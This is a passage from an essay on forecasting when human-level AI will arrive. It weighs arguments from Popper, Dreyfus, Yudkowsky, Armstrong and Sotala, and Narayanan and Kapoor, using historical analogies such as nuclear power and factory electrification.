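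Developers could avoid even that problem by scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it, copying its parts without knowing what they do. Armstrong and Sotala consider this one of the few proposals for which there is a convincing case that only hard work remains. But the leading AI companies are not building their models this way.

### Ideas that nobody has had

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper published a short argument against predicting history:

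1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The second premise is a point of logic. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this in 1981 with a man in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, and in doing so invents it. By the same reasoning, if human-level AI depends on a radically new idea, nobody can predict that idea without already having it.

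The same reasoning applies to other technologies. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His forecast left out the nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had yet thought of. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it soon after reading a newspaper report of the speech. He reasoned that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process would sustain itself. He did not know which element would do this, and physicists identified uranium only after the discovery of fission at the end of 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

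Yet H. G. Wells had already given a date in a 1914 novel, in which a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms. Wells was lucky with the year, but he was able to make the prediction with no idea how the process would work. The man in MacIntyre's example invents the wheel because he describes its construction. He could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads without inventing anything. Forecasts of human-level AI likewise describe what a machine will do, so Popper's logic doesn't rule them out.

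The argument also doesn't rule out predicting how often ideas arrive. Davidson estimates that a notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being proved each year. A list of 100 such conjectures should then yield about six proofs in a decade, with about a 0.3% chance of none. This forecast doesn't require knowing which conjectures will be proved or how. For any one conjecture, a forecaster can say little more than that it has about a 6% chance of being proved in that decade. The estimated annual rate is probably too low now, because it predates the recent proofs by AI.

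Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, and progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, are usually late, but not absurdly late. Their 2012 example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers dating from 1859. They doubted that anyone could estimate when a proof would come, and thought the problem's age suggested that one wasn't imminent. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Laplace's rule, applied in 2012 to 153 years of failure, would have given a 14 in 168 chance, or about 8%, of a proof within 14 years. That estimate was reasonable despite the proof, because events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen.

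Armstrong and Sotala point out that AI is harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one respect. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, but nobody knows which insights AI still needs, or whether it needs any. They add that the problem would be less serious if any one of several insights were enough, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this.

Recent AI progress has looked more like working through the list of 100 conjectures than like trying to prove a single one. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, through many improvements that no outsider could have described in advance. A forecaster can extrapolate that rate as long as such improvements are enough. If human-level AI also requires one particular idea, as nuclear power still did in 1933, the rate is of very little use for predicting when it will arrive.

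### The first step and the last

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for half a century, thought researchers kept mistaking early success for progress towards their goal. He called this the first-step fallacy, a name he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that if you keep going you will reach the sky. Early success shows that a method can do the early tasks. Later tasks may need something the method cannot supply, so early success is no basis for predicting that the method will reach the goal, let alone when.

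He was largely right about the AI of his time. Programs in the 1960s solved puzzles and proved simple theorems by following explicit rules. Their designers expected to extend the rules to the rest of life, but couldn't, because the programs had no good way to determine which of countless everyday facts mattered in a given situation.

Early success can also mislead forecasters when the method is right. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the slow-progress view of AI, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of playing against itself. Waymo had to test each improvement in real traffic, and some 20 years after the work began, its cars still did not take passengers on freeways or in snow. Waymo's early prototypes led to a working service, but forecasters could learn almost nothing from them about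 how long it would take.

Dreyfus's conclusion is too strong because later steps are better evidence than the first. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that today's methods will lead to human-level AI, and thinks that if they don't, they will fail at one of ten hurdles, each equally likely. Clearing the first hurdle raises her estimate only from 50% to 53%, but clearing six raises it to 71%. She has to list the hurdles in advance, and she may leave out the one that stops the methods.

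AI has since overcome several difficulties that critics named in advance. Dreyfus thought computers would struggle to resolve ambiguity and pick out what was relevant, and the Winograd puzzles tested much the same abilities. Language models now do both well enough to complete software tasks that take a person days. This is far beyond where he expected rule-based programs to stop, although developers used a very different method. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 is therefore a reason to apply his argument to language models less confidently than he applied it to rule-based programs.

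His successors have named different obstacles, with some justification. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies in thinking about AI, the first being that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Arvind Narayanan made a more recent version of the argument in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave to machine-learning researchers in July. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and knowing when a task has gone wrong, rose by only five or ten percentage points. If employers care mostly about reliability, AI has been improving only slowly at what matters most to them.

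Narayanan also doubts that AI is close to human creativity. He suggests that people working on a hard problem improve the way they represent it to themselves, which is why sleeping on it can help. He thinks today's models can't do this and are nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He calls these ideas hypotheses and admits that nobody understands human creativity well enough to test for it clearly.

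Two months later, OpenAI published its models' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This is consistent with his broader view that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to verify, since a computer can check a proof. But it makes his doubts about creativity harder to maintain. Most people would have called the solution creative if a person had found it, and if no result that a computer can check is creative, then no mathematical achievement could count as evidence against him.

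### Waiting for an alarm

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky used this experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that people who see smoke wait to see how others react, and that a fire alarm gets them moving because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He thought nothing would do the same for human-level AI because experts don't agree on any event that would show it is near, so there will be no moment before it arrives when everyone accepts that it is close.

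Yudkowsky thought experts couldn't provide the signal because an achievement can look distant even to the people who are about to make it. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another was confident that no program would get 80% or 90% on the Winograd puzzles. That prediction held, but a program reached about 90% soon afterward, in the second half of 2019.

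Events since 2017 have mostly supported his view. The release of ChatGPT came closest to an alarm. AI researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier, and thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. The developers did not pause, and researchers' forecasts still differed by decades. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI and Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, while others saw a modest improvement. Neither AI's gold medal at the mathematical olympiad nor the claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived ended the disagreement.

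*AGI is not a milestone*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody will know when developers have built AGI, even afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan, who write the newsletter, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the first test in 1945 could doubt that it had worked, and the weapon changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither a clear sign of success nor such immediate effects from AGI, because developers can't check in a laboratory whether a system meets a definition based on its effects, and meeting one based on test scores may not lead to any effects.

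The atomic bomb also came without an agreed warning, as unprecedented inventions often do. A few physicists saw by 1939 that it might be possible, others doubted it, and secrecy then kept almost everyone else from finding out until August 1945. Human-level AI differs because people may still be arguing about whether it exists after it has arrived.

Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about when people will agree and act, and a forecaster doesn't have to wait for that. She can look at the time horizon or the pace of research inside AI companies and change her mind on her own, as the AI Futures Project did in November. For her, the argument shows only that if experts would disagree both when human-level AI is three years away and when it is thirty, their disagreement is not evidence that it is thirty years away.

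Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that detects when agents can do enough to transform a particular field. The system would measure what agents can already do rather than predict what they will do, and people would still have to agree on the thresholds.

### AI as normal technology

The opposing view is that AI is a technology like any other. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, because a new method has no economic effect until someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage can only happen so fast, and the last is the slowest.

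Narayanan's main example is electric power in factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts and shafts, and gained little. The large gains came when they saw that electricity could carry power to wherever a worker needed it, and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line. Working this out, along with new ways of training and hiring, took about 40 years.

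The use of AI so far fits this pattern in some ways. Second Thoughts quotes a finding from the 2025 essay that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has been fastest in software, but Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, doing the coding and debugging instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

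Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified and narrowed the thesis. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's mind. They also acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separated their claim about jobs from their claim about misuse, since a criminal with a dangerous tool doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. He also agreed that AGI is already here, in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving.

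Someone can accept all of this and still find it hard to say when AI will reach human level. The date of a large economic effect is the date of the capability plus the time people take to adopt it. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 8 years for the capability and 10 years for adoption. If the errors are independent, her typical error for the economic effect is √(8² + 10²), or 12.8 years. Learning the exact date of the capability would reduce this only to 10 years, so it hardly matters to an economist. But a study of how factories adopted electricity would not reduce the 8-year error. Forecasts of HLMI or FAOL concern only what machines could do, so Narayanan and Kapoor's knowledge of adoption, the subject they know most about, doesn't help with them.

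They don't think AI's capabilities are harder to predict than its social effects. As evidence, they cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to describe the world up to 2026. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong, as he conceded. This gives some support to forecasting AI capabilities by ordinary methods, at least up to five years ahead.

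How soon AI becomes capable may depend partly on how quickly people adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields AI will improve only by learning from real use, as Waymo's cars did. Tests can be a poor substitute for real use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI has advanced fastest in software engineering and mathematics, which have so far needed less feedback from real use.

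The comparison with electricity may also fail if AI becomes good enough. A machine that met the definition of HLMI could plan how to redesign a factory and retrain its workers, which an electric motor could not do. Second Thoughts similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, so that employers would not have to reorganise them. Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the machine. For instance, a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly someone designs it. He is probably right about medicine, but a company that lets AI do its accounts has fewer such obstacles.

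*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is right, because even a completely new kind of machine could spread slowly through an economy full of old buildings, contracts and laws. So far the economic evidence supports the claim that the effects are gradual. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average GDP growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. We would expect these figures if adoption is slow, but also if AI still can't do most jobs, so they don't help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

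### Which arguments are about minds

Popper's argument applies to any invention that needs a new idea, and Rutherford's mistake illustrates it as well as any example from AI. The first-step fallacy also occurs outside AI. Alchemists made progress with acids and distillation, but this brought them no closer to turning lead into gold by chemistry. Yudkowsky took his examples of advances that came without clear warning from aircraft and nuclear physics.

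The argument that we lack a theory of intelligence separates human-level AI from fusion, but not from the steam engine or other inventions that came before their theories. The argument is specific to minds only where the goal is unclear. Newcomen could tell whether his engine was lifting water, whereas AI researchers disagree about which abilities a machine must have to count as human-level. That disagreement would also make it hard to recognise when human-level AI had arrived.

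Some arguments about minds conclude that a machine will never have one. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that the mind is not a machine, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove, yet a human can see that the statement is true. Armstrong and Sotala reply that nobody has written down the equivalent statement for a human being, so nobody knows whether people would pass the same test. They add that Lucas assumes a working program would behave more like an ideal reasoner than like a person. An ideal reasoner could prove everything that follows from its rules, which neither programs nor people can do.

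A forecaster who took Lucas's argument seriously would not need a new method. Davidson assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. A forecaster who does the same multiplies each probability on her timeline by 0.9, so a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 becomes 45%.
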